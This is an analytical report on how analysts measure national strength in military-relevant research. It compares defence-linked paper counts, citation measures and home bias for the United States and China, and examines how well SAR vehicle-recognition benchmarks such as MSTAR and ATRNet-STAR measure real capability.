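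Even the affiliation test is hard to apply to research centres inside universities. The Stevens Institute of Technology, near New York, runs a systems engineering centre for the Pentagon, but most of the centre's researchers give only the institute as their affiliation. A search for the centre's full name found no papers, and a search for the institute found more than 10,000. The director supplied a list of about 400 that came from the centre. Probasco and Toney left Stevens out but included the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which does mostly defence work, although some of its papers come from NASA projects.

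These choices make comparisons with China unreliable. CSET's two studies attribute 715,884 papers on all subjects over ten years to China's security forces, and 136,008 over 22 years to the US Defense Department. However, five-sixths of the Chinese papers come from CNKI, which has no American counterpart in the data, and the Chinese total includes the police. The two countries also organise research differently. The PLA runs large universities whose staff and students all count as military authors, while the Pentagon pays civilian universities for much of the same kind of work. An analyst who counts all of Beihang's papers as Chinese military research should at least consider how to treat the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which hosts a Pentagon research centre and is the most frequent university co-author in Probasco and Toney's data.

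### American defence money and Chinese co-authors

Probasco and Toney also counted papers that Defense Department authors wrote with colleagues in China. They found 2,330 between 2000 and 2021, or 2 percent of the total. The annual number peaked at 245 in 2019 and fell to 219 in 2021. They found fewer than 25 papers a year with the Seven Sons, and that number fell steeply in 2019. A few dealt with plainly military subjects, including sensor jamming, drones and swarms.

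The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party applied the funder test to papers from 2014 to 2024. It reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers had collaborated on about 8,800 papers with American researchers who had defence or intelligence funding, according to Local 10's *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says* (2024). That is nearly four times CSET's number in half as many years.

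*Fox in the Henhouse*, the second report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, came out in September 2025 and covered June 2023 to June 2025. It found about 1,400 papers that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese partners. More than 700 of them involved what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base, which it defines to include the PLA, the Seven Sons, every university that SASTIND helps to run, designated defence laboratories, state arms companies and the intelligence services. That is about 350 papers a year, compared with under 25 when papers are counted by employment instead of funding on the American side and with a much shorter list of institutions on the Chinese side.

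The committee's figures are not entirely consistent. Its report gives more than 300 grants, while the Associated Press' *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* gives about 700, worth more than $2.5 billion. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), puts the number of defence-linked papers at about 800. The $2.5 billion overstates what was spent on research with Chinese partners, because a grant normally supports other work besides a joint paper.

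The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed the SAFE Research Act to cut off federal science funding to researchers who work with institutions controlled by foreign adversaries. It would have covered the previous five years and counted even conference participation as collaboration, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA conference bill is released* (2025). The Association of American Universities opposed it. More than 750 scholars signed a letter against it, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). Congress left it out of the defence act for 2026. The final act kept a narrower provision that bars the Pentagon from funding fundamental research with certain Russian and Chinese institutions unless the department grants a waiver, according to the American Institute of Physics.

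Most of the tightening has come from government agencies. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science in many fields, announced a full ban on work with restricted institutions and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The Pentagon's list grew to 130 institutions the same month and now includes leading civilian universities such as Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. In August the Pentagon gave 30 American universities two weeks to review their foreign partnerships and end any the Pentagon considered a problem, or risk losing funding (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports that all 30 had complied by October, taking more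 than 80 actions to end relationships.

Joint papers will probably become rarer as a result, but that would not mean either country's abilities had changed. Some Chinese authors may also have a new reason to give a different affiliation.

### Britain, Russia, Iran and Israel

Britain's defence ministry, like that of the United States, relies on civilian universities, and it acknowledges this in its 2025 industrial strategy, according to the intelligence company Strider (2025). Counting papers by military affiliation therefore misses much of the relevant work. British papers also appear in studies of China because the PLA sent scientists to Britain. Joske estimates that it sent about 500 in the decade after 2007, as many as to the United States.

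The Pentagon's list includes institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'* counts 88 of the 130 in mainland China. The affiliation test works well for the best-known institutions in Iran. Malek Ashtar University of Technology belongs to Iran's defence ministry and Imam Hossein University to the Revolutionary Guards. Russia's defence ministry has its own military academies, but an analyst has to search Russian-language journals to find much of what they publish.

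Military service is compulsory for most Israeli citizens, so an engineer's past service is weak evidence that a paper is tied to the armed forces. Better evidence is a current post at an arms manufacturer, such as the state-owned Rafael or Israel Aerospace Industries, or a grant from the defence ministry's research directorate.

### Whether a link shows a military purpose

People who treat a link as a serious warning cite what Chinese institutions say about themselves. Joske quotes a Chinese education ministry publication as saying that training NUDT students at the University of Cambridge would greatly raise the country's power in defence, communications and precision navigation. NUDT specialists advised students to choose foreign hosts whose research continued their work at home. Richard Fisher, an analyst of the Chinese military quoted by the security-risk research company Kharon, argues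 that Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong produce research and talent that can support the PLA as well as the economy. The House committee goes further and regards every project with Pentagon funding as potentially useful to an armed force.

Critics say this reasoning goes too far. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, told Hollingsworth that the August announcement implied wrongdoing without any evidence, and she worries that universities will have to answer for partnerships that began before the list existed. Some Pentagon officials told the House committee that research should stay open if it is neither controlled nor classified. Abigail Coplin, a scholar quoted in the 2024 coverage, warned of harm from "over-securitization". China's commerce ministry called the listings "baseless smearing", according to Reuters' *China says it will defend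 its research institutions after US sanctions list*.

Joske, a strong critic of collaboration with the PLA, thinks the benefits may outweigh the risks in a small share of cases, such as a neutrino experiment at Daya Bay that involves NUDT. He also warns that failing to separate work with the PLA from other work with China could discredit all collaboration with China. ASPI rates institutions by their "proximity" to the military and security services. These ratings measure risk and don't establish what any one paper is for.

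A university may reasonably refuse a partner because of a link to a defence laboratory, since it is acting on a risk, but an analyst estimating military capability needs to know what the research led to. The House committee's examples include a 2025 paper by American researchers in Texas and Arizona and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang. It covers the mathematics of making a series of decisions under uncertainty, and one of its grants came from the US Navy for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems". The grant is good evidence that the US Navy wants swarms that can survive an attack, and the collaboration means that Beihang, a Chinese defence university, knows the method. Neither fact shows that the American or the Chinese navy has such a swarm.

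## Counting papers and weighing citations

After collecting the papers on finding ships in radar images and deciding which have a military link, an analyst can compare countries. The simplest measure is each country's share of the papers. Other measures use citations, institutions, co-authors or patents to better estimate quality, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold for military technology.

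### Shares of all papers

A country's share is its number of papers divided by the world total for the same field and years. Analysts who treat the share as a measure of research effort assume that a paper represents about the same amount of work everywhere. They also have to decide how to credit joint papers. Under whole counting, a paper by one Chinese and two American authors adds one to each country's total. Under fractional counting, it adds a third to China's and two thirds to America's. Whole counting favours countries whose researchers often work with foreigners, and it can make national shares add up to more than 100 percent.

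Laefer and Hua measured China's share of remote-sensing papers at 47 percent. They searched Engineering Village, a service that combines two engineering databases, for journal articles on remote sensing or photogrammetry (measurement from photographs), and kept 72 journals devoted mainly to those subjects. The search returned 247,145 records, but many papers appeared in both databases or under two abbreviations of one journal's name. Removing the duplicates left 126,479 papers, so skipping this step would have nearly doubled the count.

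The table gives the American and Chinese shares of the papers from the ten leading countries in each period.

| Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1970 | 88% | not in the top ten |
| 1971–1980 | 70% | not in the top ten |
| 1981–1990 | over 50% | not in the top ten |
| 1991–2000 | 48% | nearly 4% |
| 2001–2010 | 36% | 23% |
| 2011–2020 | 21% | 44% |
| 2021–2023 | 12% | 62% |

The top ten produced about three quarters of the world's papers in the last period, so the United States produced 9 percent of all papers and China 47 percent.

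The American share of remote-sensing papers fell from 88 to 9 percent, but American researchers were publishing roughly a hundred times as many papers a year in 2021–2023 as in the 1960s. The world published fewer than 15 a year in the 1960s, so the 88 percent comes from fewer than 150 papers. By 2021–2023 the world was publishing 13,456 a year, and the American share, 9.29 percent, was about 1,250. China's output grew much faster over the same period.

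The design leaves out most of what a military analyst would want to know. Laefer and Hua did not separate military from civilian work. They did not use citations, so a routine paper counts as much as an important one. They excluded conference papers because not all conferences review submissions and the pandemic disrupted travel. Nearly all the records are in English, so China's total would probably be larger if the study covered more Chinese journals. Papers also don't show how many satellites a country has in orbit.

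The figures on funding are weaker than those on authors. The shares of papers with Chinese funders (53.8 percent) and American funders (5 percent) appear to be based on only the ten funders that authors thanked most often. Only two American agencies were in that group after 2010, so grants from smaller American funders are missing and the 5 percent is probably too low. The study also gives 53.83 percent as the combined share of all ten leading funders in 2011–2020. The match with the Chinese figure for the next period may be a coincidence or a copying error.

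### Highly cited papers and leading institutions

Analysts often count only high-impact papers so that weak work doesn't inflate a country's total. ASPI's tracker does this for each of its 74 technologies. ASPI says it divides the credit for a paper equally among its authors, and divides an author's part again if the author lists more than one institution. On a paper with five authors, someone with posts in Beijing and Singapore earns 10 percent of the credit for each city. A country's share is its total credit over five years, divided by the world's.

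ASPI checks the leader with a second measure, the H-index. A country has an H-index of 50 if 50 of its papers have at least 50 citations each and it doesn't have 51 papers with at least 51. If the two measures give different leaders, ASPI considers the race too close to call.

Anyone who relies on these shares assumes that citations reflect importance and do so quickly. The 2026 update covers papers from 2021 to 2025, and a paper from late 2025 had only months to attract citations. Schmid shows that early citations provide little information. Of 40,988 journal articles on AI from 2017–2018, 48 percent had no citations when he made his calculation, and seven citations put an article in the top tenth.

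ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. A high rating requires the leading country to have at least three times the high-impact research of its nearest competitor and at least eight of the world's ten leading institutions. A medium rating requires at least twice the research and five of the institutions. Everything else is low, so the risk is rated low if the leading country has 3.5 times its nearest competitor's research but only four of the top institutions.

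The Strategist reports that China leads in 69 technologies in the 2026 update, up from 66 a year earlier, and that 41 are rated high, up from 33. Autonomous systems and advanced robotics both moved from medium to high. Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner* reports that computer vision, which is close to target recognition, had already reached high in the December 2025 update. These ratings, like the rest of the tracker, describe research effort, not the current level of anyone's technology.

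China's measured lead in autonomous systems grew quickly. For 2018–2022, ASPI gave China 26.2 percent of the high-impact papers and the United States 21 percent, a lead of 1.25 to one. China had three of the top ten institutions, and the rating was low. The rating for 2021–2025 was high, which means a lead of at least three to one. Because the two periods share two years, China must have pulled far ahead in the newest papers, unless some of the change came from ASPI's revisions. ASPI improved its search terms and its list of institution names in 2024, but it does not publish the search terms, so outsiders can't tell how much these revisions mattered.

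Small fields have a different problem, which is that one or two papers can decide which country leads. ASPI's first report found only 871 papers on space launch systems, of which 95 were high-impact. The United States had 19.67 percent of those and the runner-up had 18.24 percent, a difference of little more than one paper. The machine-learning set had 526,738 papers, yet each field counts as one technology in a headline such as "69 of 74". ASPI's *Research*, a page of answers to users' questions, explains that its overview of all technologies also weights them equally.

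Counting top institutions also depends on how institutions are defined. ASPI treated the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with its 116 institutes, as one organisation in 2023, and the academy now ranks first in 30 technologies. ASPI once treated the University of California the same way but split it into separate universities in 2024. Splitting a large institution can remove it from the top ten or put several of its parts there, so the effect on the risk rating is hard to predict.

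The word "monopoly" may also mislead. Anyone can read a published paper, so a country that publishes most of the papers doesn't control the results. It may have most of the people who understand them best, which is the concentration ASPI wants to measure. Turning that expertise into a monopoly over products would also take factories, materials and customers.

### RAND's four measures

Schmid used AI to test the four measures in the method he wrote for RAND. The first is the number of high-impact papers, meaning those in the world's top tenth by citations. His example is Germany, which published 1,060 papers on AI and machine learning in 2015. When he did the calculation in August 2019, a paper from 2015 needed more than 18 citations to be in the top tenth. Germany had 210 such papers, so its score is 210. That is 20 percent of its papers, twice the rate for the world as a whole. Schmid uses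 whole counting, so a paper with one German author among ten counts fully for Germany.

The second measure, network density, is supposed to show how closely a country's researchers work together. It is the number of pairs of organisations that have written a paper together, divided by the number of possible pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n organisations. Schmid assumes that more collaboration is better, because earlier studies found that teams tend to produce more highly cited work.

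The published densities don't really measure density, because dividing each country's ties by the same number, about 633 million possible pairs, reproduces the figures for all nine countries. The ranking therefore follows the number of ties. The United States has 173,624 ties and a density of 0.027 percent, while Japan has 28,540 ties and a density of 0.005 percent. Dividing instead by the possible pairs among each country's own publishing organisations would put Russia first and the United States last, but that ranking is no more believable, since a small community is easier to connect.

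A few huge collaborations can also dominate the count. Russia has 86,460 ties from only 688 articles, or about 126 per article. One paper with authors at 100 organisations creates 4,950 ties, so a handful of such papers could explain most of Russia's total. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* uses a simpler correction for size when it compares pairs of countries, dividing the number of joint papers by the average of the two countries' output.

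The third measure adjusts patents for quality. Schmid multiplies a country's patents by the average size of its patent families, meaning the number of countries in which an inventor files the same patent, and divides by the world average. Filing abroad costs money, so Schmid reasons that inventors do it mainly for their better ideas. In 2017–2018 China had 18,646 AI patents with an average family size of 1.1, and the United States had 3,442 with an average of 2.3. The adjustment lowered China's total to 14,875 and raised the American total to 5,091, reducing China's lead from more than five to one to about three to one.

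Giving more weight to patents filed in more countries is risky for military technology. A company that sells radar software only to its own country's air force has little reason to file abroad, and its government may forbid it. The company's patents would count for less than those on a consumer product sold in ten countries, however good the radar software is.

The fourth measure, organisational capacity, adds the number of organisations that published at least one paper to the number that obtained at least one patent. An organisation that did both counts twice. Schmid assumes that having more organisations is better. ASPI instead regards a country as dominant when it has most of the leading institutions. China could do well on both measures, but a country with two outstanding laboratories and few others would do badly on Schmid's.

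On these four measures, the United States ranked first in high-impact papers, density and organisations, and second in patents. China ranked first in patents, second in papers and organisations, and fifth in density. Schmid does not combine the results into a single index, partly because doing so would hide a country's weak points. The order of countries can also change with the weights, and earlier studies of innovation indexes found that it often does. Schmid admits that without an index, his method can't always identify a leader.

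### Who cites Chinese papers

Citation counts can make a country's research look stronger than it is when its researchers mostly cite one another. Home bias is the tendency to cite work from one's own country more than its quality alone would explain. Large countries receive many citations from home even without this bias, because many of the world's authors live there, so a test for bias needs to estimate how many home citations size alone would produce.

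Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, examined 3.75 million articles from 461 leading journals, published between 2000 and 2021, and 202 million citations to them. They define a country's home bias as

home bias = (share of its citations that come from home) − (its share of the world's papers).

For China the first share is 57.2 percent and the second about 14.9 percent, a bias of 42.3 points. The American shares are 37.1 and 21.2 percent, a bias of 15.9 points. Iran and India rank next after China, at 23.2 points each. China's bias was already 28.5 points in 2000 and grew afterwards, and it was the largest of any country in 18 of 20 fields. Distance and language did not explain the bias.

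Qiu and colleagues then recalculated the national totals, reducing home citations to the number a country's size would predict. For China, this meant counting each home citation as about a quarter of a citation. China's total fell from 16.9 million to a little under 10 million, which moved it from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) disagree in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, which analyses more than 44 million papers in Web of Science. They shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each paper gave and received, to find what share would go to work from the same country by chance, then divided the actual share by that figure. Chinese authors still cited home work more than chance would predict, but the ratio had fallen for about 15 years and was no higher than in other major countries. Two of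 the three work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a Chinese government programme on innovation strategy funded the study. However, readers can check the method, and a disagreement like this can come from how home bias is calculated.

One study subtracts the expected share of home citations from the actual share, and the other divides the actual share by the expected one. The two methods can show opposite trends even when authors' citing habits stay the same. Suppose authors in one country always cite its papers five times as readily as foreign authors do, and the expected share is the country's share of the world's papers. When the country produces 5 percent of the world's papers, about 21 percent of the citations to its work come from home, which is 16 points above the expected share and 4.2 times as large. When it produces 20 percent, 56 percent of the citations come from home, which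 is 36 points above the expected share but only 2.8 times as large. The difference has more than doubled, while the ratio has fallen by a third.

A fairer test compares how often home and foreign authors cite a country's work, relative to the number of papers each group writes. By this measure, the figures from Qiu and colleagues show Chinese authors citing Chinese articles about 7.6 times as often as foreign authors do. The ratio is about 2.2 for the United States, about 10 for India and about 20 for Iran. On this evidence, China's home bias is well above America's but not the highest. Deng and colleagues find a smaller gap, perhaps because they used all the journals in the database and credited each paper to its first author's country.

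A country's strong preference for citing its own research has several possible causes. Qiu and colleagues suspect that favours and hierarchy are a cause in Chinese science, and they found that domestic citations in countries with a strong home bias were less likely to match the subject of the cited article. Deng and colleagues point out that a country leading a field will cite its own work because that work is the best available. This seems plausible for subjects such as radar image recognition, where most of the relevant papers may be Chinese.

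Foreign researchers may also cite Chinese papers too little. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, found that American chemists cited Chinese articles 28 percent less than articles from other countries, after controlling for quality. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found that, among the most research-active countries, China and Japan were the least cited by other countries. If neglect abroad partly explains why so many citations of Chinese papers come from within China, giving those citations less weight penalises the papers a second time.

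These corrections apply to total citations, while ASPI counts papers above a cut-off, but the problem exists there too. A Japanese government institute cited by Deng and colleagues found that 62 percent of citations to China's top-10-percent papers came from China, while 24 percent of citations to American top-10-percent papers came from the United States. NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026), which summarises a study by Nagaraj and Yao of 44 million papers, gives a similar range for China, 58 to 68 percent, and reports that it holds even for breakthrough work.

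The correction by Qiu and colleagues leaves China with 58 percent of its citations and the United States with 84 percent. If each country's count of high-impact papers fell in the same proportion, some of ASPI's findings would change. A Chinese lead of three to one over the United States would become about two to one, and the technology would no longer rate high. A lead of 1.25 to one, like the one in autonomous systems in 2018–2022, would become a narrow American lead. This is a rough calculation, and the true effect could be larger or smaller depending on how many papers sit near the cut-off.

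### Bonuses, paper mills and AI-written papers

Cash rewards for publishing can distort both counts of all papers and counts of high-impact ones. Schmid cites evidence that such payments led to a glut of weak papers in China, and for that reason counts only high-impact papers. But ASPI notes that Chinese researchers also received large bonuses for papers in top journals, which encouraged them to send their best work to English-language journals instead of Chinese ones. This could raise China's share of papers in Web of Science even if the research itself hadn't changed. The same report cites news from February 2020 that China had banned cash rewards for papers, so the incentive may have weakened midway through the period that many studies cover.

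Paper mills are businesses that sell manuscripts, often with invented data, or places on a list of authors. Their products directly raise a country's share of papers. They can also increase the number of high-impact papers, even if nobody cites the mills' own products. In a field with 1,000 genuine papers, 100 rank in the top tenth by citations. If mills add 500 papers that nobody cites, the top tenth grows to 150, and 50 more genuine papers qualify. Countries gain high-impact papers without having done better research, but their shares of those papers may hardly change.

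The shares do change when the mills also sell citations. If each of the 500 false papers has 30 references, they add 15,000 citations, which the sellers can direct to paying customers. That is enough to lift many papers past a cut-off like Schmid's 18. ASPI excludes retracted papers, but that helps only after someone has caught them.

Papers written with language models create a different difficulty, because much of the research behind them may be real. Suppose a team needs six months for its experiments and two months to write them up, and a model cuts the writing to two weeks. The team can now produce 23 percent more papers a year, because it starts its next experiments sooner. A team writing in a second language might have needed four months for the text, so cutting that to two weeks would raise its output by 54 percent. If one country had only teams of the first kind, another had only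 teams of the second, and both had published the same number of papers before, they would now have 44 and 56 percent of the combined total. An analyst would see the second country pull ahead because its teams had saved more time on writing, although neither country had gained researchers or money.

The effect makes it risky to compare paper counts from years before and after language models came into wide use. Laefer and Hua's last period, 2021–2023, includes the first year of ChatGPT, and they set aside its possible influence. But they say that machine learning had already raised output, perhaps more than any other cause, because researchers can reuse old images or generate artificial ones instead of collecting new data. A 2023 paper may therefore represent less fieldwork than a 2003 paper, even if a person wrote every word. Comparing countries within the same year is safer than following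 one country's count over time, though it doesn't help if some countries have gained more from the new tools than others.

### What defenders of counting reply

The best-known critic of ASPI's tracker is Zhang (2023), an associate professor at the University of Technology Sydney. Her main objection is probably that research output doesn't necessarily reflect the ability to innovate. She writes that less than 4 percent of Chinese universities' research output becomes industrial capability, a much lower rate than in most industrial countries. She also objects that citation measures favour large organisations, whose many members can cite one another.

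ASPI acknowledges in its 2023 report that the tracker can't cover classified work, that manufacturing lags behind research, and that citing one's own compatriots helps countries with many papers. Its main defence is that highly cited science feeds into inventions. Patents refer to about 80 percent of the most cited 0.01 percent of papers, 60 percent of the top 0.1 percent and 40 percent of the top 1 percent, but almost never to papers in the bottom half. These figures make a good case for looking at the very most cited papers, but the tracker counts the top 10 percent, and most of those papers lie outside the groups for which ASPI gives numbers.

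ASPI also replies that it considered patents, venture capital and national research budgets, but found those data harder to compare between countries. It is now working on adding patents to the tracker. Its staff argue that scientists want their most important work in well-known journals, so a database of such journals should capture it. That argument is weaker for military researchers, who may not be free to publish their most important work. ASPI points to cases where strong research came before weapons, such as China's hypersonic missiles and Iran's drones.

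Defenders have a stronger case when the lead is large. Home bias, bonuses and false papers would have to be severe to erase a lead of five or six to one, and it would be odd if they were severe in every technology at once. Much smaller distortions could erase a lead of 1.2 to one. It also matters whether the search terms are public. Schmid prints the exact search he used for AI papers, so another analyst can rerun it and find its faults. ASPI says it hides its terms so that countries can't manipulate later rankings. That is a reasonable worry, but it means readers have to trust results they can't reproduce.

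### One field, three rankings

The measures can give conflicting results even when the data are clean. Suppose researchers worldwide published 2,000 papers on finding ships in radar images over five years, and 200 of them were high-impact. Researchers in three invented countries wrote 1,500 of the papers, and the average patent family in the field covers 1.5 countries.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
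|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 900 | 400 | 200 |
| **Share of all papers** | **45% (1st)** | 20% (2nd) | 10% (3rd) |
| High-impact papers | 70 | 76 | 24 |
| **Share of high-impact papers** | 35% (2nd) | **38% (1st)** | 12% (3rd) |
| Patents | 300 | 80 | 150 |
| Average patent family | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| **Quality-adjusted patents** | 220 (2nd) | 128 (3rd) | **300 (1st)** |

Averaging the three ranks puts A first. Giving the share of high-impact papers four times the weight of each other measure, because quality seems more important, puts B first. Giving patents that extra weight instead, because they are closer to products, puts C first.

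## What target-recognition papers show

Rankings like these don't show how well any country's software recognises a ship. For that, an analyst has to read the papers, which usually report an accuracy. On the best-known test for military vehicles, accuracy has been near 99 percent for several years. But researchers have known since 2004 that much of this score can come from the ground around the tank in the radar image, so a high score doesn't mean the software could identify almost any tank.

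### How researchers train and score a model

Most papers on vehicles in SAR images cover only the last step of target recognition, which is naming an object that the software has already found. They usually proceed as follows:

1. Researchers collect radar images of known vehicles and cut out a small square, called a chip, around each one. A typical chip measures 128 by 128 pixels.
2. They label each chip with the vehicle's type and set some chips aside for the final test.
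3. A neural network processes the other chips and gives each possible type a score. A training program then adjusts the network so that the correct type scores higher next time, and repeats this over the whole set. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, went through one set 30 times.
4. The researchers keep the version that does best on a small group of chips they held out of training.
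5. They run that version on the test chips and report its accuracy, the share it names correctly.

Readers should compare the accuracy with chance, which is 10 percent for ten types and 2.5 percent for forty. The network usually has to pick one of the types it was trained on, so it will label a farm tractor as a tank or a truck.

A score for the last step, naming the target, also leaves out errors made in earlier steps. If the software finds 90 percent of the vehicles and names 99 percent of those correctly, the whole system gets about 89 percent right. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a survey from the PLA's university NUDT, propose four criteria for a complete system. A typical accuracy figure covers only part of the first, which is finding targets with few false alarms. The others are coping with new targets and sensors, working under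 interference such as jamming, and running within the power and memory limits of an aircraft or satellite.

### MSTAR

Much of the world's research on vehicle recognition uses one American data set, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The Air Force Research Laboratory, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced it in 1995 and 1996, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). An airborne radar with a resolution of 0.3 metres imaged the vehicles from almost every side. Nine of the ten vehicle types in the standard test are of Soviet design, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, and the tenth is an American bulldozer.

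In this test, researchers train a model on 3,671 radar images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees (the radar's angle below the horizontal) and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. A two-degree change alters a radar image very little, so the test images look much like the training images.

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), another paper from NUDT, estimates that more than half of all studies of SAR target recognition still use MSTAR. It attributes the dataset's popularity to its balanced mix of vehicles and to its images coming with raw radar measurements, which many other datasets lack. Papers on new methods, such as *FSCE* (2026), still report MSTAR scores.

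MSTAR scores are therefore a poor guide to national capability. A Chinese team that reaches 99 percent on the test has shown that its software can classify American radar images of vehicles that Americans selected. Readers cannot tell from this result how good Chinese radars are, or whether the software would recognise American armour, since the only American vehicle in the test is a bulldozer.

Teams are also hard to rank by these scores. A team with 99 percent accuracy misclassifies about 32 of 3,203 images, and one with 99.5 percent misclassifies about 16. Because everyone has the images, researchers can adjust their methods until they do well on them. A survey of MSTAR methods, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), recommends a new test with labels that researchers can't see.

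### Naming a tank from the grass around it

MSTAR's most serious flaw is the background in its images. According to Liu and colleagues, most of the public images come from one flat stretch of grass. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) add in *SARATR-X* that vehicle type correlates strongly with where the radar imaged the vehicle. If every image of a T-72 shows the same patch of ground, a network can learn to recognize the ground instead of the tank. The collection details are not public, so outsiders can't confirm the cause.

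The effect is well established. Shaya traces it to papers by Schumacher and two co-authors in 2004 and 2005, which showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting the background that training and test images share. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing found that a network with 97.6 percent accuracy relied on the background for six of the ten types. When Belloni and colleagues removed the background from the test images, a trained network's accuracy fell from 98 percent to 33 percent, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle (27 percent).

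Chinese military researchers know that target-recognition networks can rely on the background of an image. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) estimated how much each part of a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image contributed to each network's answers. They used the background's share to measure how much the network relied on the wrong evidence.

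Shaya repeated the basic experiment with a modern network. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every MSTAR chip, leaving a border 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested a new network on what remained. It identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time. With the whole image, accuracy was 99.1 percent.

When Shaya did the reverse and kept only a square around the vehicle, accuracy was 98.5 percent. The vehicle therefore contains enough information to solve the test. This doesn't contradict the drop to 33 percent that Belloni and colleagues found, because their network had trained on complete images and learned to depend on the background, while Shaya's trained without it.

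Researchers disagree about how much removing the background improves recognition. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that networks trained on the vehicle alone do much better than those trained on complete images. Shaya saw no gain on MSTAR's standard test, where the shared background helps, but did find one on unfamiliar terrain, using a newer data set from China.

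### ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese replacement

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They hired a Beijing company, the Institute of Stealthy Engineering Technology, which used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special-purpose vehicle. The vehicles stood in a city, a factory and woodland, and on sandstone and bare soil. The drone flew at 120 to 400 metres, mostly between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., and the radar pointed down at four angles from 15 to 60 degrees. The images resolve details of 12 to 15 centimetres, about twice as fine as MSTAR's.

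The published size is 194,324 images, more than ten times MSTAR's 14,557. Shaya points out that this total counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, and that the public release holds 97,375 distinct chips. That is still nearly seven times MSTAR's size. Dataset sizes in this literature often need checking. For example, *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026) lists MSTAR at 116,598 images, eight times the figure Liu and colleagues give.

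Liu and colleagues tested ten classification methods, first on a random split of all the images and then with one condition changed between training and testing. One of the ten was SARATR-X, NUDT's own large model.

| What changed between training and test images | Best accuracy of the ten methods | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar band (X to Ku) | 89.2% | 89.2% |
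| Polarisation, the orientation of the radar waves | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (15 degrees to 30, 45 and 60) | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Terrain (sandstone and bare soil to city, factory and woodland) | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% | 26.4% |

The methods coped fairly well with a new band or polarisation but did badly with new terrain or a new viewing angle. An armed force would have to expect both of these, since it can't control where enemy vehicles are. Liu and colleagues write that they have found no good method for either. Methods that had to find the vehicle as well as name it also did badly on new terrain, where the best detection score was 37.2 out of 100, down from 95.5 on the random split.

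The method that did best on new terrain was also trained to outline the vehicle, which suggests that the background is much of the problem. Shaya's results support this. His network scored 96.8 percent on the terrain it trained on and 22.8 percent elsewhere, so a shortage of training images can't explain the drop. A network given only the background scored 75.6 percent on familiar terrain and 6.9 percent on new terrain, so it had learned background cues that were misleading elsewhere. Blanking out everything but the vehicle raised accuracy on new terrain to 30.8 percent, which still left more than two thirds of the vehicles misidentified.

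Shaya also measured how a gap in viewing angle affects accuracy, using the same number of training images each time. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees, and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help.

Shaya also ran a test closer to what armed forces face, because their reference images cover some vehicles better than others. Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and of ten other types at only the first, then tested it at the second. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly identified the ten types 9 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when it had no images of any type at the second angle. It mistook 89.5 percent of the images of those ten types for one of the other 30. An armed force is most likely to lack images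 of its opponent's newest vehicles, and software of this kind would tend to misidentify them as familiar ones.

### SARATR-X and learning without labels

Labelled radar images are scarce because few people can interpret them, so Li, Yang and colleagues designed SARATR-X to learn mostly from unlabelled ones. During training, the model receives only part of each image and predicts features of the rest, such as edges. Researchers can then adapt it to a particular task with a few labelled examples.

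The 2024 version trained on about 180,000 images from 14 public data sets, including MSTAR, two other American collections, and images from Chinese and European satellites. Training took eight Nvidia RTX 3090 cards, which are sold for playing video games, so computing power is no great obstacle to research of this kind. SARATR-X scored 85.2 percent on MSTAR with one labelled image of each vehicle and 95.9 percent with five. The best earlier methods had scored 80.7 and 90.3 percent.

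The model was trained on unlabelled images that included MSTAR's own, apart from those in the test, so it had already processed many pictures of the same ten vehicles in the same field. Recognising a vehicle from one labelled image would be very useful against a weapon that has just appeared, but a military would not have that many pictures of a new enemy vehicle.

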